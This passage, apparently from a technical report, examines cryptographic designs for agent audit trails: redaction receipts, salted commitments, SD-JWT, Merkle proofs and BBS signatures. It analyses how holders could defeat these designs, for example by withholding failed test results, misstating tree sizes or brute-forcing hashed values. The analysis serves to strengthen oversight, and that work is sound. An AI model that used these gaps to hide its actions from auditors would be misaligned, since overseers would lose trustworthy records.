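In Oswal's worked example, an agent tries to email Jane.Doe@Customer.COM with the subject "patient 778812 discharge summary" and two attachments. The service receives the domain customer.com, the body size of 2,048 bytes and the number of attachments. That is enough to apply a rule against emailing outside the company.

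The customer's software also sends a SHA-256 digest of all the parameters, which it computes before removing anything. It first writes the parameters in a canonical form, with fixed ordering and spacing, so the same parameters always give the same bytes. An auditor who later obtains the original parameters can check them against the digest. Because the digest does not depend on the tiers, the company can reclassify a field without invalidating older log entries. If the digest covered the reduced version instead, a verifier would need to know which tiers applied on each date.

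The digest can prove only what was among the parameters. In the worked example, the parameters include the size of the email's body but not the body itself, so the log cannot prove what was written in the email.

The service never sees the original parameters, so it has to trust the customer's software to compute the digest honestly. Oswal finds this acceptable partly because the log is evidence about the customer's own agent, and a customer who forged a digest would be forging evidence about itself. This is less reassuring to an outside investigator who suspects the customer, because the customer could submit the digest of a harmless email, send a different one, and later produce the harmless email, which would match the digest. Oswal suggests a future cryptographic proof that the reduced values come from the parameters behind the digest. Such a proof wouldn't show that the agent used those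 parameters.

Oswal restricts the customer's software more where a false statement could not be detected later. The service itself records which field definitions applied and rejects any request that tries to supply them. For the tier rules, both sides compute a digest of the rules they used, and the service compares the two. A mismatch may mean the customer's software is out of date or someone tampered with the rules.

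This design needs no detector, but people can still misclassify a field. If an administrator reclassifies the subject line from payload to policy, every later subject line goes into the permanent log, without a refused request to alert anyone. Customers can set a local limit that can only reduce what leaves their environment, but it is off by default.

The rules for derived fields can also fail. To remove identifiers from file paths, an early version replaced any path segment that was entirely a number or a standard identifier. It left patient-record-778812 intact because the number was only part of the segment. A test caught the error by searching the entire output for the patient's number. Oswal then changed the rule to drop the last part of every path, so the company can no longer write a rule that applies only to .csv files.

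Of the 19 fields in Oswal's own reference set, 11 leave unchanged, six leave in reduced form and two never leave. The system runs in a few private pilots, so it is unclear how well these tiers would suit other companies.

Field tiers work for tool calls with named parameters. They are less useful for tool outputs, such as R2 and R3, because these are often free text. Even a tool call may have only one field, such as the full text of a database command. Treating that field as payload would hide whether the agent read or changed the customer's record. The company could add the command type as a derived value, which would preserve some of the evidence for the agent's claim in R4.

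### Redaction receipts

Oswal objects to redacting a record as the software writes it, because an auditor then can't tell what is missing. A redaction receipt partly addresses this objection by recording each removal inside the signed record. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a format for these receipts. An Internet Engineering Task Force working group is drafting SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an architecture for registering signed statements in an append-only log.

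Emirdag's profile is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. As of July 2026, its only version was the one from April, which was due to expire on 15 October.

Under the profile, the company that runs the agent redacts and then signs a record of each significant action, such as a payment or access to regulated data. An independent custodian adds the record to its log and returns a signed acknowledgement. Each redaction receipt has four fields. If R3 were such a record, the receipt for the phone number might look like this:

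| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| field_path | Where the value was | output.phone |
| original_hash | SHA-256 digest of the original value | Digest of the phone number |
| policy_id | The policy behind the removal | customer-contact-v2 |
| timestamp_ms | The time, in milliseconds since the start of 1970 | 1793491200000 |

The company's signature covers the receipt along with the rest of the record, so the company cannot remove the receipt later without detection. A verifier can see that the company says it removed a phone number, and under which policy, and can check the number if someone with access to the original supplies it. But the receipt does not prove that the removed text was a phone number, so the company could use the same policy label to hide a failed test.

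For five types of action, including payments, credit decisions and access to regulated data, the custodian must reject a record that has no redaction receipt. This rule doesn't guarantee that signed records of regulated data and payments will never contain raw personal data, although Emirdag infers that it does. A record with a receipt for the email address would pass even if the phone number were still in plain text. The custodian can't delete a record after accepting it, so the phone number would stay in the log. The profile leaves erasure to the custodian and defines no way to do it.

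Emirdag does not require a salt for original_hash. The profile also uses plain SHA-256 for the agent's raw input, its output and each tool call.

### Checking the chain without the payload

Each record in Emirdag's profile has a header and a payload. The payload describes the action and contains the redaction receipts. The header contains two digests:

- content_hash is the SHA-256 digest of the payload.
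- chain_hash is the SHA-256 digest of four values joined end to end: this record's content_hash, the previous record's chain_hash, the time of the action and the agent's identifier.

Every input to chain_hash is in the header, so a verifier with only the headers can recompute the chain and check that no sequence number is missing. If the company withholds the payload of R3, the verifier can still see that R3 existed, when the action happened and where it belongs in the sequence.

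Two of the four steps in the profile's algorithm need the payload, although Emirdag presents checking the headers alone as full verification of the chain. One step hashes the payload and compares the result with content_hash, and another checks the company's signature, which covers both the header and the payload. With only the headers, a verifier can't confirm that the company signed anything, and anyone could invent headers that form a valid chain.

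The custodian's signed acknowledgement fills this gap because it contains the chain_hash. The verifier then has to trust the custodian, and Emirdag accepts that a custodian and a company acting together could forge the record. A company signature over the header alone would make the verifier less dependent on the custodian, since content_hash already ties the payload to the header.

### Guessing removed values

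A plain digest hides a value only if there are too many candidates to try. There are at most 10¹⁰ ten-digit phone numbers, so an attacker who has `original_hash` for the number in R3 can try them all.

Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that in tests by Specops, one RTX 5090 gaming graphics card computed 27,681.6 million SHA-256 digests per second. At that rate, trying all 10¹⁰ possible phone numbers takes 10¹⁰ ÷ (2.77 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.36 seconds. An attacker who doesn't know whether the number contains spaces or hyphens can try ten formats in under four seconds.

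The password in R1 may be harder to guess, depending on how someone chose it. These are the times to try every candidate on one card:

| Removed value | Candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit phone number | 10¹⁰ | 0.36 seconds |
| One of 10 million common words or passwords, then four digits | 10¹¹ | 3.6 seconds |
| Eight random lower-case letters | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 7.5 seconds |
| Eight random characters from a keyboard | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 days |
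| Random 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.9 × 10²⁰ years |

A plain digest is therefore safe for a randomly generated API key of this length, but not for most passwords that people choose. A deliberately slow hash function, such as bcrypt, which was designed for storing passwords, helps only somewhat. In the same tests, the card computed 304,800 bcrypt digests per second, so trying all the phone numbers would take about nine hours.

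The attacker can recover the phone number without a separate digest of it if the holder shows R3 with only the number blanked out, along with a plain digest of the whole original record. The attacker fills the blank with each candidate number, hashes the complete record and looks for a match. An ordinary signature on the original record also lets the attacker test guesses, though more slowly. Hash chains and Merkle trees over unsalted records have the same weakness.

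Oswal's digest covers all the parameters of an action together, so an attacker has to guess every missing one at once. In the email example, the attacker would have to guess the recipient, the subject line and the digests of both attachments, which is probably infeasible without copies of the attachments. But if an action's only unknown parameter were a six-digit patient number, the card could try every possibility in about 36 microseconds. The log also records the size of the original parameters in bytes, which helps an attacker rule out candidates.

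Guessing can also help an honest verifier. If a detector wrongly removed "214 passed, 0 failed" from R2 but left its plain digest, the verifier could try likely test counts and recover the result without the holder's help.

### Salted commitments

The recorder can prevent guessing by generating a random salt for each value and computing a commitment:

C = H(salt || value)

The symbol || means joining the salt and value end to end. The recorder puts C in the signed record and gives the salt and value to the holder. To reveal the value later, the holder gives both to the verifier, who recomputes C and compares it with the C in the signed record.

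A commitment must be *hiding* and *binding*. Hiding means that someone who sees C but not the salt can't learn the value. With a random 128-bit salt, an attacker would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts for each possible phone number. Binding means that the holder can't later present a different value for the same C. Doing so would require finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, which is not practical.

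The salt must have a fixed length, or the holder can misstate the value without breaking the hash function. Suppose the recorder commits to the value "19 failed" with the salt "a7" by hashing the text "a719 failed". The holder could later give the salt as "a71" and the value as "9 failed". These join to form the same text and give the same digest, so the holder could hide ten test failures.

The salt must also stay secret until the holder reveals the value. By contrast, a website usually stores each password's salt next to its digest. Those salts stop an attacker from using one precomputed table of digests against every account, but they do little to protect a single guessable value. An attacker who knows the salt can still find a phone number in 0.36 seconds, so the holder has to guard the salt as closely as the number itself.

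If the holder destroys every copy of a salt and the original value, C remains in the record and the signature still verifies, but nobody can check a value against C any more, even the customer who knows the number. This is useful for deletion, and a later section describes the related method of destroying encryption keys. A dishonest holder could also use it to make a removed test failure permanently uncheckable, so the verifier may want an independent custodian to keep a second copy of the salt.

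### Keyed hashes

A keyed hash uses one secret key for many values. The standard construction, HMAC, hashes the value with the key and then hashes the result with the key again. An attacker who sees the output but doesn't have the key can't test guesses at the value.

But anyone with the key can test guesses. If the holder gives an auditor the key to check one phone number, the auditor can also recover every other phone number hashed with it. The holder could instead keep the key and tell the auditor whether a candidate matches, but then the auditor has to trust the answers. If each value has its own salt, the holder can reveal one value and keep the rest hidden.

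To avoid storing millions of salts, a recorder can derive each one from a master key, the record number and the field name. The holder can still reveal the salts one at a time. But deleting a single salt achieves nothing, because anyone with the master key can compute it again.

| Method | Who can test a guessed value | Do equal values give equal digests? | After destruction of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
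| Plain digest | Anyone | Yes, everywhere | There is no secret, so guessing remains possible |
| Salted commitment | Anyone with that value's salt | No, if every salt is new | Nobody can check that value |
| Keyed hash | Anyone with the key | Yes, under the same key | Nobody can check any value under that key |

### How equal digests link records

Even without guessing the removed value, a reader can link traces that contain the same digest. If the digest of ana@client.example is in R3 and forty other traces, the reader can tell that all forty-one involve the same email address. Plain SHA-256 also produces the same digest at every other company, so anyone with a marketing list can hash its addresses and look for matches.

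The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has brought cases over this kind of matching. The FTC's *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) describes a 2015 case against Nomi, which tracked shoppers through stores using hashed network identifiers from their devices. The hashes were unreadable, but each device's hash stayed the same. In another case, the FTC alleged that the counselling service BetterHelp sent hashed email addresses to Facebook, knowing that Facebook would work out whose they were.

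The frequency of a digest can also reveal the value behind it. If a field in an agent's log can only be "approved" or "refused", it has only two digests under a given key. A reader who knows that the agent approves most requests can tell that the more common digest means "approved". Using a new salt for each occurrence of a value prevents this.

A verifier sometimes needs these links, for example to tell whether a later command concerned the customer in R3. One solution is to store a pseudonym and a salted commitment for each removed value. The pseudonym comes from a keyed hash with a different key for each trace, so it shows where the value recurs within that trace but not across the company's other traces. The commitment lets the holder reveal the value later without disclosing the key.

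### Committed arguments in Mandato

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) is a proxy between an agent and its tools. It checks each tool call against a signed authorization (a mandate), which might permit payments up to a certain amount or to certain accounts, and records the call and the proxy's decision in a hash chain. The log doesn't accumulate personal data because it replaces sensitive arguments with hash commitments, which the company can open later.

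The proxy sees the raw arguments, so a verifier has to trust it to commit to the right ones. Mandato periodically anchors the chain with an outside timestamp, and Racioppi acknowledges the usual gap between anchors. Mandato is still being built and has an evaluation plan but no results. Racioppi doesn't specify how to compute the commitments or whether they include a salt.

The salt is especially important because other fields in the log can narrow down the hidden values. Each entry refers to the mandate and lists which of its conditions the call satisfied. If the mandate permits payments to three accounts and the call passed the check, the hidden account must be one of those three. With plain digests, a reader who can see the mandate can identify the account in at most three guesses. A secret salt would prevent that, but if the mandate allows only one account, the reader already knows which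 it is. A company that hides arguments therefore also needs to decide who may read the mandates.

### Rules for hashed card numbers

The payment card industry already requires secret keys for this kind of hashing. Its data security standard, PCI DSS, lets companies hash stored card numbers to make them unreadable. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How can hashing be used to protect Primary Account Numbers (PAN)* explains that Requirement 3.5.1.1 calls for a keyed cryptographic hash of the entire number. The Council's *Do PCI DSS requirements for keyed cryptographic hashing apply to previously hashed* (2023) gives 31 March 2025 as the start date and exempts numbers that companies had already hashed.

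Card numbers are easy to guess from their hashes. The last digit is a checksum, so a 16-digit number has at most 10¹⁵ possibilities, which the RTX 5090 could hash in about ten hours. Many companies also keep a shortened version with the first six and last four digits. That leaves six unknown digits, and the checksum rules out nine in ten combinations, so only 100,000 remain. The PCI Security Standards Council (2025) advises companies not to store the hashed and shortened versions together. If they must keep both, it suggests secret salts and separate storage, among other controls.

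These rules appear to conflict with Emirdag's profile. Emirdag says the profile may be relevant to PCI DSS, among other frameworks, because the standard requires audit trails. But a redaction receipt for a card number would contain a plain SHA-256 digest of the number, and Requirement 3.5.1.1 calls for a keyed hash. A company that uses the profile for payments should replace original_hash with a keyed hash or leave the card number out. The Council recommends removing card numbers that a company does not need to recover.

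### European and US regulators on hashed personal data

European regulators give similar advice for records that nobody can erase. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted final guidelines on blockchains. According to El Derecho's *El Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos aprueba las Directrices* (2026), the EDPB recommends keeping identifying data in a company's ordinary systems and putting only cryptographic proofs, such as keyed hashes or commitments, on the chain. An append-only log of agent traces creates the same conflict with a person's right to have data deleted, even if it isn't a blockchain.

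Whether a commitment still counts as personal data may depend on who has it. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the EDPB's draft follows a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in taking a "relative" approach, under which the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. Under this approach, the plain digest of the phone number in R3 would probably be personal data for anyone with a graphics card. A salted commitment would remain personal data for the holder, who has the salt, but might be anonymous for a verifier who can't get it.

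Earlier EDPB guidelines, from January 2025, seem stricter. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*, data stays personal under them if the company or someone else can link it back to an individual. On that reading, the commitment would be personal data for the verifier too, for as long as the holder kept the salt. The draft on anonymisation was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on anonymous data web scraping and blockchain*, so the final version may differ. For now, a company would be safer treating commitments as personal data while anyone has the salts.

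In the United States, the FTC is mainly concerned with what companies promise. Its staff do not object to hashing for security, but they warn companies not to claim that hashed personal data is anonymous and say they will act against deceptive privacy claims. A company that removes phone numbers from its traces but leaves plain hashes of them should therefore not tell customers that the traces contain no personal data.

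## Disclosing parts of a signed record

A salted commitment lets the holder reveal one removed value and prove it is genuine. Selective disclosure extends this to a whole record. The recorder commits to every part the holder might later want to hide and signs the result once. The holder can then show different parts to different readers. The signature stays valid because it covers only the digests of those parts, which the holder never changes.

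### SD-JWT

In November 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (RFC 9901), a standard by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell. It defines a format called SD-JWT, which extends the JSON Web Token, a signed document of named fields that websites often use to pass on a user's identity. A person can use the same SD-JWT to prove an address to one organisation and a birth date to another. For an agent trace, the recorder would be the issuer, which is the standard's term for the party that signs.

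Suppose R3 has separate fields for the customer's email address and phone number. To let the holder hide the phone number, the recorder takes these steps:

1. It generates a random salt, preferably of at least 128 bits, and writes a short list containing the salt, the field name "phone" and the number.
2. It encodes the list as plain text. The standard calls this text a Disclosure.
3. It hashes the Disclosure and puts the digest in R3 in place of the phone field.

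The recorder does the same for the email address with a new salt. It shuffles the two digests so that their order doesn't show which is which, signs the record, and gives the holder the signed record and both Disclosures. The signed part of R3 then looks like this:

```
{
  "record": 3,
  "kind": "tool output",
  "_sd": ["digest of one Disclosure", "digest of the other"]
}
```

The record number and kind are in plain text, so every reader can see them. A verifier needs some fields, such as the issuer's name and the expiry date, to judge whether a document is valid. Fett and colleagues forbid issuers from making those fields hideable. In a trace, the same rule should cover the sequence number, the time and the total number of records.

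To show only the phone number, the holder sends the signed record with the phone Disclosure. The verifier then does the following:

1. It checks the signature and confirms that the key belongs to the recorder.
2. It hashes the Disclosure and looks for the digest in the signed record.
3. It puts the field name and value back into the record.
4. It rejects everything if a Disclosure matches no digest, or if the same digest occurs twice.
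5. It deletes any digests that have no Disclosure.

If the holder changes one digit of the phone number, the new digest isn't in the signed record, so the verifier rejects the whole package. The verifier can't tell that the other field is an email address, because the field's name is inside the Disclosure the holder withheld.

### Missing lines and decoys

Deleting unmatched digests works well for identity documents but is risky for evidence. Suppose a failing test run printed two lines, "205 passed" and "9 failed", and the recorder made each line hideable. If the holder withholds the second line, a standard verifier returns a list containing only "205 passed", with no sign of a gap. The signed record still has the missing line's digest in its original position, so an auditor's software should print a marker for each unmatched digest.

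A go-between can also remove lines, because the recorder's signature doesn't protect the set of Disclosures. A consultant who receives both lines could drop "9 failed" before forwarding the record to the customer. The standard's optional key binding feature guards against this. The recorder includes the holder's public key in the signed record. The holder then signs a digest of the record and the chosen Disclosures, along with the intended reader, the time and a fresh random value. The customer has to insist on key binding, since the consultant could remove the holder's signature too. If the customer keeps that signature, the company can't later deny what it chose to show.

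The number of digests in a record can reveal information. If a customer service agent's records have a "medical note" field only for customers with a health condition, an extra digest would identify those customers even to someone who couldn't read the note. The recorder can prevent this by adding decoy digests to the other records. A decoy is the digest of a random number and has no Disclosure. Fett and colleagues recommend decoys whenever the number of fields, or the existence of a particular field, would reveal something sensitive.

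Decoys make a trace weaker as evidence, because a verifier can't distinguish them from withheld text. A company that hid "9 failed" could claim that its digest was a decoy. An honest company would also struggle to prove that a digest really was a decoy, because the holder never receives the random number behind it. A recorder could reasonably use decoys among fields of customer data but not among test results or in the list of records.

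### Committed fields in Acta receipts

An SD-JWT needs a 43-character digest for each item that the holder can hide. If a single SD-JWT held a trace of a million such records, the digests would take up at least 43 megabytes, and the holder would have to send them all to reveal one record. A Merkle tree replaces these digests with a single root hash.

Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, uses a Merkle tree in this way. The draft defines Acta receipts, which record whether a policy allowed an agent to use a tool. It is an individual Internet-Draft and expires on 2 March 2027. In an optional "commitment mode", the software that issues the receipt commits to fields as follows:

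1. For each field, it writes the name, a salt of at least 16 bytes and the value in a canonical form.
2. It sorts the fields by name, comparing the names byte by byte.
3. It computes each leaf digest as H(0x00 || field), where 0x00 is a single byte.
4. It combines digests in pairs as H(0x01 || left || right) until only the root remains.
5. It puts the root in the receipt and signs the receipt.

Each leaf includes the field's name, so the holder can't present one field's value as another's. The two prefix bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of digests as a field. The sorting rule ensures that different programs compute the same root from the same fields.

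Sorting by bytes could put a trace's leaves in a different order from the run, because R10 sorts before R2. A recorder that names fields after records should therefore pad the numbers with zeros, as in R02 and R10.

### Proofs for R2 and R4

Suppose the recorder treats each of the five records as a committed field. Farley's rule splits the leaves at the largest power of two below their number, then splits each part in the same way. The largest power of two below 5 is 4, so R0 to R3 go on the left and R4 is alone on the right:

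```
            root
           /    \
          C      L4
        /   \
       A     B
      / \   / \
    L0  L1 L2  L3
```

Revealing R2 takes three sibling digests, L3, A and L4, as in the earlier example of a Merkle tree. The holder now also sends the record's name and salt, which the verifier needs to compute L2. To reveal R4, the holder needs to send only one sibling, C, and the verifier computes:

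- L4 = H(0x00 || R4 with its name and salt)
- root = H(0x01 || C || L4)

The verifier uses the leaf's index, counting from zero, and the number of leaves to work out whether each sibling goes on the left or the right, because the proof doesn't include this. Farley warns that many programs pad the tree to a power of two, here eight leaves. A verifier built that way would require three siblings for R4 and reject a correct proof.

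A holder that reveals both records could send just L3 and A, because the verifier can compute L4 from R4. Farley defines proofs only for single fields, so under the draft the holder would send four digests.

A more serious gap in the draft is that the issuer signs the root but not the number of leaves. The holder supplies that number with each proof and can misstate it. Suppose the holder reveals R4 but describes it as the second leaf in a tree of two. Its only sibling would then be the first leaf, and the holder can supply C in its place. The verifier again computes H(0x01 || C || L4), gets the correct root and accepts. Only one record appears to be hidden, when four are. The recorder can close this gap by signing the number of leaves next to the root.

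### Proof length

Each level of the tree roughly halves the number of remaining leaves, so a proof for a tree with n leaves needs at most log₂ n digests, rounded up. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes.

| Leaves | Most digests in one proof | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 960 bytes |

With a million records, a proof needs at most 20 digests, because log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.93, which rounds up to 20. Some proofs are shorter because the tree splits unevenly, as it did for R4. The first 983,040 records need 20 digests each, and the last 64 need only 12.

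### How finely to divide a trace

The recorder also has to decide how much text to put in each leaf. For example, a trace of 200 records with five fields each might contain 20,000 lines of text, or 200,000 tokens. At about four characters per token, the text takes up 0.8 megabytes. The table shows what each choice would add.

| One leaf per | Leaves | Salts, at 16 bytes each | Digests in SD-JWT form | Longest Merkle proof |
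|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 200 | 3.2 KB | 8.6 KB | 8 digests |
| Field | 1,000 | 16 KB | 43 KB | 10 digests |
| Line | 20,000 | 320 KB | 860 KB | 15 digests |
| Token | 200,000 | 3.2 MB | 8.6 MB | 18 digests |

With one leaf per token, the salts take up four times as much space as the text, unless the recorder derives them from a master key. A Merkle tree adds a 32-byte root to the signed record, however finely the record is divided into leaves.

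Separate proofs can also take up a lot of space when the holder reveals most of a trace. If the holder hid one line and sent a proof for each of the other 19,999, the proofs could total up to 9.6 megabytes. A combined proof would need only the digest of the hidden line, because the verifier could compute everything else.

Finer divisions preserve more readable text but reveal more about what is missing:

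- **Record:** The reader learns that a record exists and where it comes in the run. Hiding the password in R1 also hides the rest of the file.
- **Field:** The reader can also count the hidden fields in a record. This doesn't help with R1 if the whole file is one field.
- **Line:** The holder can hide a password that has its own line and show the rest of the file. But if a database query prints one line per customer, the number of hidden lines shows how many customers it found.
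- **Token:** The holder can hide a single word. The number of hidden tokens gives a rough length for the removed text, and the words around it may make it easy to guess.

A digest has the same length whatever text it covers, so a hidden leaf doesn't reveal the length of its text, but other parts of the record may. Acta receipts have an optional field called payload_digest, which contains a plain SHA-256 digest of a tool output, the output's size in bytes and, if the issuer chooses, its first 256 characters. Suppose this field gives the size of the file in R1 as 143 bytes, and the holder shows every line except the password's, a total of 118 bytes. The hidden line must then be 25 bytes long. If it starts with "DB_PASSWORD=" and ends with a line break, the password has 12 characters.

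The plain digest would also let an attacker test guesses, and the preview would contain the entire file, including the password. Farley forbids API keys and other sensitive parameters in receipts, but software that fills in the preview automatically could easily break this rule. A recorder should leave payload_digest out for sensitive outputs or replace it with a salted commitment.

SD-JWT lets a recorder hide the number of parts by putting digests inside a Disclosure. For a query that returns many customers, the recorder can commit to each row separately and then commit to the list of row digests. A reader initially sees one digest and can't tell how many rows there are. The holder can then open the list and reveal a single row. Opening the list shows how many rows it has, unless the recorder added decoys.

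Very small leaves also make it easier for a holder to mislead. If each word of "tests not passed" is a leaf, the holder could withhold "not" and reveal "tests passed". Farley sets a minimum unit for a similar reason. An Acta receipt can list the evidence behind a decision, and each entry has a state, such as "satisfied", and a source. The holder has to reveal the whole entry or none of it, since a reader can't judge "satisfied" without knowing its source. For R2, the recorder could put the command and the complete test summary in one leaf.

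### Secrets in the middle of a line

Some programs store a database login in a single line, such as:

```
postgres://billing:k7Wq2m@test-db.internal/invoices
```

Suppose one line of the record contains both the password k7Wq2m and the address that identifies the test database. If the whole line is one leaf of the hash tree, the holder has to withhold all of it to keep the password secret, because the verifier needs every byte of the line to recompute its digest. Splitting the line into new leaves would change the root, and the recorder would have to sign again. The recorder therefore has to choose the divisions before signing.

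A secret detector can help to choose them. The recorder puts each flagged string in its own leaf instead of deleting it. The line above would become three leaves, with the password in the middle one. The holder could then hide that leaf and reveal the other two.

If the detector flags harmless text, the holder can reveal the leaf that contains it. If the detector misses the password but someone notices it before the line goes out, the holder can still withhold the whole line, though the company then loses that line as evidence.

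### Evidence bundles with whole messages

Some agent logs use Merkle trees without allowing partial disclosure. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes one designed for disputes between organisations whose agents exchange messages. In its example, a doctor's agent refers a patient to a consultant, the consultant's agent orders an MRI scan, a laboratory's agent returns the result, and an insurer receives a claim. For each message, the system stores a bundle containing the signed message, an inclusion proof and a signed root. Some policies also require evidence that the sender had authority to act. A reviewer can check the bundle later without access to the original systems. With every check switched on, the prototype rejected all 17 invalid or incomplete cases in the main rejection tests.

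Each leaf in this tree is H(0x00 || H(m)), where m is the whole message. The reviewer has to hash m and check the sender's signature over it, so the holder can't hide one field and leave the rest verifiable. This is acceptable if the reviewer is allowed to read the whole message. But in a dispute about the insurance claim, the reviewer would see the case identifier and any examination identifier in the message, even if neither was relevant.

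Because the leaves have no salt, an inclusion proof can expose messages outside the dispute. The proof usually contains the leaf digest of a neighbouring message, as the proof for R2 contains L3. In a hospital's log, that message might be another patient's referral. A reviewer who could predict most of it could guess the remaining fields and check each guess against the digest, unless the message also contained a random value.

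Alshammari and Bahsi's design signs the number of leaves together with the root, so a holder can't misstate that number, which is possible with an Acta receipt. The design could also support partial disclosure without changing the tree. The sender would replace sensitive fields in the message with salted commitments and give the holder the salts and values. A reviewer would check the message as before, and the holder would open only the fields that mattered to the dispute.

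### BBS signatures

When a holder shows parts of the same SD-JWT to two readers, both receive the same signature and digests. By comparing them, the readers can tell that their parts came from the same record and combine what they know, such as the customer's phone number from one part and the text of a complaint from the other. Fett and colleagues point out that readers can link the two disclosures even if the holder reveals no hidden fields.

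BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, prevent this kind of linking. The recorder signs a list of fields with one signature, whose size doesn't depend on the number of fields. The holder keeps that signature private and computes a proof that it has a valid signature on a list containing the revealed fields. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing else about the signature or the hidden fields. The holder uses new random values each time, so two proofs from the same signature look unrelated.

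*The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2026) notes that readers may still be able to link disclosures through distinctive revealed values or the total number of signed fields. A trace with 1,437 records might be recognisable from that number alone. BBS proofs also grow by 32 bytes for each hidden field, so revealing one record out of a million would take about 32 megabytes, compared with 640 bytes for a Merkle proof.

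Linking is often useful for agent traces. A verifier normally wants to know that R2 and R4 came from the same run, and two auditors can compare roots to check whether a company showed them different versions of a trace. If a company does need to prevent linking, a simpler option is for the recorder to sign several copies of a record, each with new salts and rounded times, so that the holder can give each reader a different copy. Fett and colleagues note that the issuer could still help a reader link the copies. That risk matters less for traces than for identity documents, because the recorder has already seen the whole trace.

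BBS is not yet a finished internet standard. The January 2026 draft expired on 12 July, although the IETF's *Crypto Forum (cfrg)* page still lists it as an active document of the research group. At a meeting on 24 July, Bernstein, Kalos and colleagues (2026), in *BBS Core, Pseudonyms & Blind BBS*, presented two small changes to the main draft and asked whether to seek another review by a panel of cryptographers. In April, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C, 2026), which sets web standards, published a related specification for using BBS in digital credentials. It is a Candidate Recommendation Draft, a stage before final approval.

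According to Looker and colleagues, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge BBS signatures but couldn't recover hidden fields from existing proofs. Forgery is a particular concern for traces that must serve as evidence for many years. Acta could keep its hash tree and would need to replace only the signature over the root. Farley already recommends ML-DSA-65, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, for new deployments.

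## Redactable and sanitizable signatures

A salted Merkle tree lets the holder leave out parts of a signed record while the signature stays valid. Cryptographers call such signatures redactable and have precisely defined what they should prevent. Some redactable signatures let the signer name parts that nobody may remove. Others hide the fact that anything is missing, which is usually a drawback in evidence.

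Derler, Pöhls and colleagues (2015), in *A General Framework for Redactable Signatures and New Constructions*, trace redactable signatures to two proposals. In 2001 Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng proposed content extraction signatures, which let the holder of a signed document compute a new signature on the parts he wants to show. A verifier can then check that the extract comes from the original signer without seeing the rest. For an agent trace, the signer is the recorder. Johnson, Molnar, Song and Wagner published a similar idea in 2002, as part of a study of signatures that survive certain changes to the signed data.

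Derler and colleagues define a redactable signature as four algorithms:

- Key generation produces a private key and a public key.
- Signing takes the private key, the message and a description of the permitted removals. It produces a signature and sometimes extra data for whoever will redact.
- Redaction takes the public key, the signed message and a list of parts to remove. It produces the shortened message and a signature that fits it.
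- Verification takes the public key, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects.

Redaction doesn't need the private key, so the holder can redact years later without contacting the recorder. A salted Merkle tree nearly fits this definition because the holder can redact a leaf by withholding its text and salt.

### Three security games

Cryptographers define security through games against an imagined attacker with realistic computing power. A scheme is secure if no such attacker can win noticeably more often than by chance.

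In the unforgeability game, the attacker may request signatures on any messages it chooses. It wins by producing a valid signature on a message that is neither one of those messages nor a permitted redaction of one. Suppose a failing version of R2 contains the lines "205 passed" and "9 failed", and the recorder allowed either to be removed. A copy that changes "9 failed" to "0 failed" would be a forgery, but a copy that omits the line would not. Unforgeability therefore guarantees that the recorder signed every visible line, but the visible lines may still be misleading.

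In the privacy game, the attacker chooses two messages and a redaction of each that leaves the same text. For example, the messages could be two configuration files that differ only in the password, which the redaction removes. A referee picks one file at random, signs and redacts it, and gives the result to the attacker. The attacker then has to say which file it was, and a guess is right half the time. An unsalted hash tree fails this test because the attacker can hash both passwords and see which digest matches.

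The transparency game uses a single message and a redaction. Depending on a coin flip, the referee either signs the full message and then redacts it, or signs the shortened message as if it were new. If the attacker can't tell which happened, the scheme is transparent. A verifier who received "205 passed" under such a scheme could not tell whether the test program had printed anything else. Every transparent scheme is private, but a private scheme need not be transparent. For example, a salted Merkle tree keeps the redacted text private but shows a digest where the text was.

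*Computing on Authenticated Data* (Ahn, Boneh and colleagues, 2012) defines a stronger form of privacy called context hiding. Even someone who has the original signed document can't tell from an extract's signature that the extract came from that document. The paper's scheme for text allows only unbroken quotations, so nobody can turn "I do not like fish" into "I like fish". The same rule would stop a holder from turning "tests not passed" into "tests passed". But a holder leaving out the password in the middle of R1 would need two separate quotations, and the signatures would not show that both came from the same file. The signatures are also large, with n log₂ n group elements for n characters, or about 10,000 for 1,000 characters.

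### A tree of seeds

Johnson and colleagues' best-known construction is a Merkle tree whose salts all come from one random value. *Signature Redaction (Johnson-Merkle)*, an online tutorial, provides working code for it. Suppose the configuration file in R1 has eight lines, with the password on line 4. The recorder first builds a tree of seeds from the top down:

```
                 s
             /       \
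          s0           s1
         /  \         /  \
      s00    s01   s10    s11
      / \    / \   / \    / \
line 1   2  3   4 5   6  7   8
```

It then signs the file as follows:

1. It generates one random seed, s.
2. It expands s into two new seeds with a one-way function, expands each of those in the same way, and continues until every line has its own seed. These eight seeds are the salts.
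3. It builds a Merkle tree over the salted lines and signs the root with an ordinary signature.

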